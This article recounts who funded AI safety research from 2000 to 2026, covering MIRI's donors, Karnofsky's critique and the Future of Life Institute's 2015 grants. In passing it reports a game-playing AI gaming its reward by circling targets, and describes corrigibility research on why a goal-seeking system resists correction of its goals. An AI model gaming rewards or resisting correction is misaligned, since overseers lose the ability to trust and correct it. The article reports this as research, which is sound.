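# Who has funded AI safety research, from Elon Musk to the foundations, and why its first researchers were philosophers

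## What is AI safety research, and how does donated money reach it?

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. It began around 2000 with a few people working outside universities, and for most of its first fifteen years it depended on a small number of private donors. Many of the first researchers were philosophers, or self-taught writers asking philosophical questions. Most machine-learning engineers ignored the subject at the time. AI companies now have their own safety teams and several governments run testing institutes, but independent groups still depend heavily on charitable money.

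Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. This can be difficult even in a simple game. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored well without finishing the race. Other AI safety research has little to do with alignment, such as testing whether a chatbot gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or working out how a government could license the largest models.

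An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) outlines the usual argument that AI poses one. More capable systems will act over longer periods with less supervision. Their goals may conflict with what people need, much as the boat's reward conflicted with winning the race. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to gather resources, which puts it in competition with people who want them. Critics dispute each step, but the argument persuaded many of the field's early donors to give.

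### Neighbouring fields and a disputed border

AI ethics is research on the present harms and moral questions of AI, such as bias, privacy and accountability. Someone in AI ethics may ask whether a credit-scoring program rejects one ethnic group more often than another, and who should answer for it. Someone in AI safety is more likely to ask whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep behaving well afterwards. The two communities have argued over which problems deserve attention, and they rarely write papers together, as Roytburg and Miller showed in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

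Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines moral principles or moral judgment, and it is older than AI safety as a field. A machine ethicist might write the rules a care robot uses to decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of medicine. Alignment, as defined above, is a different goal, because a system could do exactly what its users intend without having any moral views.

Safety engineers work to prevent accidents in systems such as aircraft, reactors and medical devices. They identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. Much AI safety research is similar, such as tests of how a model performs on data unlike anything in its training. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found so much work of this sort that they regard AI safety as an extension of older safety practice. But their search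 favoured peer-reviewed papers and left out online forums, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, so their method partly explains the result.

Some writers go further and define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude theoretical work that uses no engineering methods. Their examples include arguments from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that thesis a foundation of the case for worrying about AI.

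The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research papers, found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research on making AI systems do their jobs with few harmful side effects in real use, including research on bias. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a tally of grants with figures up to 2024, covers only research on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. A grant to test a credit-scoring model for racial bias would therefore count as AI safety funding under ETO's definition but not in the *Overview*'s total.

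Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition, which includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They may be right about how researchers should divide their work, but the narrower definition is more practical for tracing donations because the largest donors have mostly given with advanced AI in mind. It also makes the sums look smaller.

It is hard to say how much smaller. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, counting only organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines. The estimate left out computer scientists who studied verification and control for other reasons. The *Overview* cites a rough estimate that academic work on topics such as robustness and transparency is worth about as much as everything effective altruists contribute, even after a heavy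 discount for being only loosely relevant, so including it would roughly double the total.

Databases have the same problem. Manifund, a website where people post proposals for donors to fund, opened a grants database named Trace in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported that the database covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding. By 1 November the figure was $3.5 billion, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some of the increase may be new giving, but the compilers had also added about a hundred funders, and they fill gaps in the public record with their own estimates.

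### Three movements

Effective altruism is a movement, founded largely by Oxford philosophers, that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Its followers compare causes by the size of the problem, how much additional money or effort would help, and how few people already work on it. In the movement's early years, very few researchers worked on AI risk, so additional support seemed likely to do a lot of good. Most ordinary members give to other causes. Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to charity, recorded $22.7 million in donations in 2021. According to the *Overview*, about 10% went to charities concerned with the long-run future.

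Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists argue that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could therefore outweigh a large benefit to people today. Many effective altruists accept this argument. Others doubt that anyone can predict a donation's effects so far ahead, and give to malaria prevention or animal welfare instead.

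The rationalist community is the group centered on the website LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, started the site in 2009, and its members discuss probability, errors of judgment and how to reason better. Yudkowsky had already helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). The community overlaps with effective altruism, but many rationalists have no special interest in charity.

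### How the money travels

The simplest route is a direct gift to an organisation the donor chooses. The money arrives without delay, but the donor has to find and judge the recipient alone. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this route to smaller donors who can spot a new group early and later refer it to a large funder. It argues that a big foundation with limited staff easily overlooks individuals and organisations that need less than $250,000.

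When a foundation makes a grant, its paid staff investigate a project and recommend a sum, which the foundation pays under an agreement that fixes the amount, period and purpose. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* record lists a typical grant of $150,000 over twelve months in 2026, as core support for a series of meetings between leading scientists. Core support funds an organisation's general running, whereas a project grant must be spent on one piece of work. At Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder in the field, staff choose the grants, usually through their own research rather than from applications, but most of the money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures.

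A request for proposals is a funder's open call that names a subject and invites applications. Reviewers rank or endorse the applications, and the funder pays for as many as its budget allows. Manifund hosted an open round in 2026 with $1 million from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It drew 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money, about $30,000 each. An open call can reach people the funder has never met, but it also requires a lot of writing from applicants who get nothing.

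Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, has about 40 such people, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give out between its main rounds. The appeal is that regrantors can act quickly, and that working researchers know who in their field is good. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post for Manifund's own programme, cites Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The post is meant to present a few successes and doesn't show how the average regrant turned out.

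Wealthy people who don't want to build a foundation or choose grants themselves can hire or consult an adviser. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving plans for major donors and recommends particular grants. It looks for clients who give at least $1 million a year. For those with over $100,000 to give, it also runs pooled funds, in which many donors contribute and a manager decides where the money goes. Companies use pooled funds too. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

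Donated money may take several of these routes in turn. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Coefficient Giving, and the fund then made grants to individuals. Anyone who adds up the two funders' grants counts that money twice. AI Impacts faced this problem in 2017, when it had to decide where to count an Oxford research centre. The centre's money had come from Elon Musk and Coefficient Giving through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk.

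### Pledged, committed and paid

Announcements of donations mix money that has only been promised with money that has been paid. Aid agencies have terms for these differences that are useful here too. *Transaction Type*, a list of codes from the International Aid Transparency Initiative, defines a pledge as non-binding notice of a future commitment. A commitment is a firm, written obligation to provide a stated sum on stated terms. A disbursement is money placed at the recipient's disposal, or simply money paid. The glossary on the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* site is looser and counts even an expression of interest as a pledge.

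The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, has promised far more than it has paid out. In 2025 it promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, with no timetable. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* called that money committed, but without named recipients or dates it was a pledge in IATI's sense. In March 2026 the foundation pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. By late September it had announced $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements, and paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund collected. All these sums cover medicine and other causes as well as AI.

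A donor's wealth is also different from the amount it gives. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation had that holding at the end of 2025 and made grants of about $41 million during the year.

Researchers can also spend grant money years after it is awarded. The Future of Life Institute awarded its first research grants in 2015, with Musk's money. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, partly because universities take months to process a grant. A chart by award date therefore shows a jump in 2015, while a chart by spending date spreads the same money over several years.

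Some funders also publish the amount they recommend, which can still change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2026 recommendations on 30 September, withdrew one three days later, and by mid-October had lowered the total by about $1.4 million. Recipients can also lose money they have already been paid. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, many had to return charitable money from its founders.

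### Main organisations and donors, 2000–2026

Most of the funders' founding dates below follow Manifund, and the entries for 2016 follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

| Year | Organisation or donor | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | MIRI | Yudkowsky starts it with the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Bostrom's research centre at Oxford; closes in 2024 |
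| 2006 | Peter Thiel | PayPal co-founder; begins giving to MIRI |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Website of the rationalist community |
| 2011 | Good Ventures | Foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge centre with Tallinn among its founders |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Non-profit that makes grants and campaigns on existential risk |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Announces $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute |
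| 2015 | OpenAI | Musk, Sam Altman and others launch it as a non-profit laboratory |
| 2016 | Coefficient Giving | Makes AI safety a focus area |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley |
| 2017 | Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled fund for small grants; closes in 2026 |
| 2018 | Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises most of Tallinn's grants |
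| 2021 | Anthropic | AI company that former OpenAI staff found |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum co-founder; gives cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Opens in February and collapses with FTX in November |
| 2023 | Manifund | Platform for regranting and public proposals |
| 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Pooled fund of AI companies and philanthropic donors |
| 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | Takes its present name and a large stake in OpenAI |
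| 2026 | Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |

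## Who paid for AI safety research before 2015?

Private donors paid for almost all AI safety research before 2015, and the sums were small. MIRI, called the Singularity Institute for most of these years, relied on gifts from its supporters and later from a few technology entrepreneurs. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford began with money from a university benefactor. Government science agencies and large foundations funded almost none of the research.

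### MIRI's donors

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded MIRI in July 2000 intending to build an AI themselves. Until 2006 its tax forms listed its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals are compatible with human values.

Few people gave much. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, listed two major gifts for March and April 2004 in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004): $7,000 from Edwin Evans and $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala. It asked every sympathetic reader to become a regular donor, even at $10. MIRI ended 2004 with about $32,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of its tax filings for 2002 to 2009. In its early years, MIRI paid Yudkowsky through research grants rather than a salary.

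MIRI's income rose sharply from 2006, when larger donors began giving. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. *SIAI* found that most of the revenue came from Thiel and a few others, not from many small donors as expected. If these large donors had stopped giving, MIRI's savings would not have covered a year's expenses.

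MIRI also earned some money from the Singularity Summit, a conference on future technology that it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. In 2009 two employees stole $118,803 from MIRI, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for that year. MIRI later won court judgments against both, and by mid-2012 it had recovered several thousand dollars.

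Jaan Tallinn was a major donor by 2011, when he discussed MIRI's merits with a sceptical charity evaluator (GiveWell, 2011). He praised the Summit as a place to spread ideas about AI risk. He also wanted more practical research, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000 in total. Tallinn kept giving to the field long after 2015, so the list doesn't show how much he gave before then. Thiel seems to have stopped giving in 2015, so most or all of his donations probably date from the early period. Edwin Evans, who gave $7,000 in 2004, appears among the largest contributors in an older version of the list.

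### Oxford and Cambridge

James Martin, who made his fortune writing and consulting about computers, endowed the Oxford school that bears his name. The school set up FHI in 2005 and later paid for its programme on the future impacts of technology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). It is unclear how much of Martin's money reached FHI, and only part of it paid for work on AI. In July 2012 MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that FHI had concentrated on AI for the past nine months and would do so for at least another year. Before those nine months, FHI had split its time among many risks and questions about the future.

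Some donors wondered which of the two institutes to support. Bostrom thought the field needed both. A university group could more easily attract academics and get policymakers to listen, while MIRI could hire people with unusual backgrounds and run projects such as LessWrong.

The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. It is unclear how much Tallinn spent on it in its first years. In July 2015 the centre and FHI shared a £1 million grant for AI research from Musk and Coefficient Giving.

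### What the 2014 budgets show

The best overall estimate comes from Seb Farquhar, who compiled a spreadsheet of budgets for a post on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog in February 2017. AI Impacts republished the post. His total for 2014 is $1.75 million, the sum of $950,000 for MIRI and $800,000 for FHI. Every other organisation in the spreadsheet has a zero or a blank for that year.

| Estimated spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
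|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, apart from Future of Life Institute grants | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI, apart from its joint centre with Cambridge | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| AI companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

These figures are rough, though they are given to two decimal places. MIRI's came from its own fundraising page and FHI's from a conversation. For companies, Farquhar guessed how many researchers worked on safety and multiplied by $300,000 each. He allowed OpenAI $150,000 for 2015, though it opened only that December. His $10.5 million forecast for 2017 included a guess of $1 million for one organisation that trains people in reasoning.

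Some of the zeros are also doubtful. The Cambridge centre was two years old in 2014 but has no row of its own. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group that already worked on AI, is listed at zero. So the true total for 2014 was probably somewhat above $1.75 million, even on Farquhar's narrow definition of the field. The spreadsheet also records who spent the money but not who gave it, so it can't show how far either institute depended on one donor.

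### Karnofsky's case against funding MIRI

The best-known argument against giving to MIRI came from Holden Karnofsky, who founded the charity evaluator GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but he did not think MIRI was a good use of a donor's money.

Readers kept asking why, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted the critique on LessWrong, and it became the site's most upvoted article, according to the LessWrong Wiki's page *Holden Karnofsky*. Cari Tuna and Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, were among those who commented on a draft.

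Karnofsky first summarised MIRI's argument as he understood it. In this argument, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. It will probably act to maximise some fixed goal, and people will be unable to stop it. Most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity, so researchers need a theory of how to give a machine a Friendly goal before anyone builds such a machine.

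**A Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Karnofsky imagined that MIRI had designed such a machine, believed it had proved the design safe, and asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the proof. He put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90% if MIRI then switched it on. The designers might have chosen the wrong values or translated the right ones badly into mathematics, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, and nobody could experiment with an all-powerful AI first.

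Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, largely agreed and added further ways a design could fail. But he argued that people who did not even try to build a Friendly AI would almost certainly get an unfriendly one. Karnofsky thought there was a safer kind of machine to build, and if he was right, Muehlhauser's argument is not a good reply.

**Karnofsky argued that MIRI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.** A tool such as Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that advanced AI probably could too. Researchers could then use a powerful tool to study safety and test possible goals before anyone built an agent. He thought MIRI was encouraging the more dangerous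 design by assuming that advanced AI must be an agent.

In a separate reply to this point, which Muehlhauser summarised, Yudkowsky argued that a tool and an agent would need many of the same parts, including a model of the world and of the user, so their designers would need the same expertise. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that a tool could also do harm in less obvious ways, since people might follow its long, complicated plan without understanding what the plan would do. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent.

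He was right about the incentive, and AI companies now sell agents. But Karnofsky had partly anticipated this argument. A team that rushed to build an agent for the sake of power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and he saw no reason to expect it to slow down for MIRI's theory. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

**The scenario was too specific.** MIRI's theory would be useful only if it fitted the form that advanced AI took. Less general systems might first change the world so much that earlier work became useless. Karnofsky compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

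Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was not committed to one design and wanted to train experts who could judge which research would stay relevant as AI changed. The case for concern required only that machines would eventually do most tasks, would not necessarily do what people wanted, and could be made safer by early research. It did not depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

This is a better defense of studying the problem than of MIRI's particular research. AI Impacts noted that MIRI's research in 2014 put little emphasis on deep learning, which became the basis of the most capable systems. Karnofsky's worry about premature theory was reasonable, even though alignment itself has become a central concern for AI companies.

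**MIRI did not look like an effective organisation.** Karnofsky thought that its staff overrated their own rationality, published little, and spent too much time on blog posts and rationality training. The theft also troubled him. He noted that few well-known experts endorsed MIRI's views. Even Thiel and Kurzweil seemed to disagree with those views, since Thiel wanted faster innovation in general and Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that the two men gave because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology.

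Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that MIRI's arguments were often vague and that its management had been poor, but said it now had better financial controls. MIRI had concentrated on attracting supporters because it had neither the money nor the people for a proper research team, which would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need mathematicians who cared about the problem.

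Some supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He rejected this reasoning, and so did MIRI's leaders, who thought the chance was not tiny. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside in a dedicated fund until better organisations appeared. He argued that withholding the money would also press MIRI to improve.

MIRI answered that improvement costs money. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept funding it through its bad years. Another commenter objected that many of Muehlhauser's reforms had cost very little. Both points could be true, since even cheap reforms need someone able to make them. Donors kept supporting MIRI, and it spent far more in 2014 than it had budgeted in 2009.

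### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Coefficient Giving and had become an advocate of funding the field. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his personal account, attributes the change mostly to a mistake about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against MIRI but hadn't bothered to publish them. He guessed that one of those arguments rested on the difference between tools and agents.

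Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no particular rebuttal to the risks MIRI described. They were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak. None of the AI researchers Karnofsky read used his own argument about tools.

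Developments in AI had also weakened that argument. Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its results, which weakened his hope for a tool whose reasoning people could inspect. He still thought tools might have some potential.

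Karnofsky's view of MIRI also improved, partly because it had become better organised. But in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) still held that many effective altruists gave too little attention to practical feedback, and he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

### Why public agencies and ordinary foundations gave so little

Public agencies were spending heavily on AI at the time. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that the US National Science Foundation gave its division for information and intelligent systems $169 million in one year around 2011. If the division split its budget evenly among three programmes, perhaps $56 million went to the one called Robust Intelligence. MIRI and FHI together spent about 3% as much in 2014. Some public money surely paid for computer science that was useful to safety, but very little went to research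 on the risks of superintelligent machines.

Karnofsky's account suggests one reason. He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the problem, which mixed technical and social questions and did not belong to any branch of computer science. Science agencies usually organise their programmes by discipline and ask established researchers to judge proposals. A proposal on superintelligence would have fitted no obvious programme, and many of the likely reviewers did not take the subject seriously.

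MIRI was also an unusual applicant. It had no university affiliation and few publications, and until 2006 its stated aim was to build a superhuman AI itself. FHI was part of Oxford and had a better publishing record, so this explanation fits it less well. But its researchers were mostly philosophers, who would have been unlikely candidates for a computer science grant.

For ordinary foundations, the problem was more often a lack of visible results. A charity that distributes bed nets against malaria can count the nets, but nobody could check whether a theory about future machines had made those machines safer. Muehlhauser listed other obstacles in 2012: the danger seemed too distant for most people to care about, was hard to picture, and sounded like science fiction or apocalyptic religion.

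It is unclear how often agencies or foundations turned either institute down, but MIRI, at least, seems to have made little effort to apply. In a strategy conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Muehlhauser said that MIRI, then thirteen years old, was "trying out grant writing to see if that works". Wealthy individuals were easier to approach, because someone like Thiel or Tallinn could decide to give without persuading a committee.

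## What did Elon Musk's $10 million pay for in 2015?

Musk's gift paid for the first open grant competition for AI safety research. The Future of Life Institute ran the competition in 2015, Coefficient Giving added a smaller sum, and the 37 winning teams shared about $6.7 million. The largest grant went to Nick Bostrom in Oxford, but computer scientists led most of the teams and received more than half the money.

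### The conference and the pledge

In January 2015 the institute was less than a year old, and almost everyone there worked unpaid. From 2 to 5 January it held a conference for 79 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and Tallinn paid for it. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covered law, the economy, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and whether such a system could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The attendees included Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

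Musk was already worried about AI. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That November, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers, who tried and failed to persuade him that he was wrong (Metz 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*).

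Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter and a longer list of research questions. Russell, the institute's president Max Tegmark, and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote the first drafts, according to FHI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter* says research on making AI "robust and beneficial" is important and timely, and that people can start on it now. A computer scientist could sign that without expecting superintelligence any time soon. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and about 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year.

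Musk announced his $10 million on 15 January. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he added that he agreed. Most of the money was meant for technical research, and the rest for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015).

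### The terms

The institute issued its request for proposals a week later, on 22 January. Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words with a rough budget, and those who passed had until 17 May to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) set the announcement of the grants for 1 July and the first payments for 1 September. The schedule was fast for academics, who had about five weeks to notice the call and think of a project.

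The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to work that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. It told applicants that good candidates for its grants would generally not be good candidates for National Science Foundation funding, so it was deliberately seeking work that public agencies were not funding.

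Applicants didn't need a degree, publications or, at first, an institution. Two of the winners, Kaj Sotala and Long Ouyang, received their grants through Theiss Research, a non-profit that administers money for individual scientists.

Musk's gift covered up to $6 million in the first round, but the institute had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. This was awkward because every project was due to start in the same month. If the institute had funded only one-year projects, costing $2 million in total, they would have used up the first year's money, and there would have been no projects to spend the other $4 million on.

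The institute also capped overhead at 15%. Overhead is what a university adds to a project's cost to cover buildings and administration. Leading American universities often charge government agencies more than 50%. Some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate an exception with their universities.

The call advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000, but the institute later told finalists, on the advice of expert reviewers, that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Of the 32 project grants awarded, ten were below $100,000 and the largest was $342,727. Several applicants told Coefficient Giving that they were thinking of withdrawing because the likely grant no longer seemed worth the work of writing a long proposal.

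Even so, nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, about 16 times what the winners received.

### Why Coefficient Giving added money

Coefficient Giving had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and followed the competition closely. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave several promising projects unfunded. Around May he and his colleagues told the institute to expect at least $1 million more. They chose the final sum, $1,186,000, at the review panel's meeting in late June because it would fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

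Besides paying for extra projects, the grant was meant to keep good researchers from losing interest in AI safety if they applied and got nothing. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant describes the competition as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. The money also solved the problem of Musk's yearly limit, since Coefficient Giving could pay for short projects, and Lempel rearranged the budgets of about ten others to fit the three-year schedule.

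Dario Amodei, then one of Coefficient Giving's technical advisers, helped Lempel with the first-round applications and joined the review panel, where he argued for 11 proposals that the other reviewers would probably have dropped. Ten advanced to the second round. Four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy credits him with those four awards but says it is not confident about how much good the projects would do.

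The two funders did not always work together smoothly. The institute was raising money from Coefficient Giving while helping it judge where the money should go. It passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were high quality, but when Coefficient Giving's staff read them, they found far fewer very strong proposals than the estimate had implied. They still thought the panel's decisions were good.

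### Why the totals differ

The $11 million in the headline of the institute's press release is Musk's whole pledge plus Coefficient Giving's contribution. The institute planned to award about $7 million of this in 2015 and keep $4 million for later. Musk's $6 million and Coefficient Giving's $1,186,000 add up to just under $7.2 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the amount awarded as $7.1 million.

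However, the 37 grants listed in the same report add up to only $6,704,830. The cost of running the competition may explain some of the difference, but the institute did not say so. The Future of Life Institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million. Grants came up for renewal each year and the institute expected to reduce or end some of them, so $6.5 million may be what the recipients were paid. The sum of the listed grants is the best figure for what the institute offered in July 2015.

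### The 37 grants

The table sorts these grants by the lead researcher's main field and by research question. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, with the number of grants in brackets.

| Question | Computer scientists | Philosophers | Other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can AI systems be made reliable, secure and easy to check? | 1,560 (9) | 0 | 0 | 1,560 (9) |
| How can an AI learn what people want, or stay under their control? | 876 (6) | 227 (1) | 468 (4) | 1,571 (11) |
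| How can a machine follow moral principles? | 675 (3) | 0 | 0 | 675 (3) |
| What should happen in law, war, the economy and the AI profession? | 394 (3) | 297 (2) | 213 (2) | 904 (7) |
| How will advanced AI arrive, and what strategy would make it safer? | 25 (1) | 1,549 (2) | 220 (2) | 1,794 (5) |
| How can researchers learn to reason better? | 88 (1) | 112 (1) | 0 | 200 (2) |
| Total | 3,619 (23) | 2,185 (6) | 901 (8) | 6,705 (37) |

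The philosophers are Bostrom, Owain Evans, Peter Asaro, Wendell Wallach, Katja Grace and Anna Salamon. The last three could reasonably be classified differently, which would reduce the philosophers' share of the money from 33% to 28%. The other fields are mathematics, psychology and cognitive science, and the social sciences.

The reliability projects were the closest to ordinary computer science. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study how an AI should behave in situations its designers never anticipated. His system would detect such situations, rule out unsafe actions, and ask a person for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received the same amount to make robots explain their decisions.

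Russell had the largest project grant, $342,727, for systems that infer people's preferences by watching them, as Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* describes. Evans, who had a doctorate in philosophy, received $227,212 to work on a problem with the same method. Most algorithms of this kind assume that people always choose the best way to get what they want, so someone who keeps putting off a tax return would seem to want to miss the deadline. Evans and his colleagues built models that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and ignorance, so that an AI could recognise when people make mistakes.

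Paul Christiano, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study a compromise between constant human supervision and none. His system would predict what a human operator would have done if consulted, and do that. It would have to predict well, and the operator would need some way to judge problems too complex for one person to follow.

MIRI received two grants. Benja Fallenstein's, for $250,000, supported mathematical models of "corrigible" agents, which would let their programmers correct a mistake in their goals. A simple goal-seeking system has a reason to resist such a correction, because it will achieve its present goal less well if someone changes that goal. Grace's grant, for $49,310, was for AI Impacts, which studied when human-level AI might arrive. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), that grant and $8,700 from FHI were enough to employ one part-time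 researcher until September 2016.

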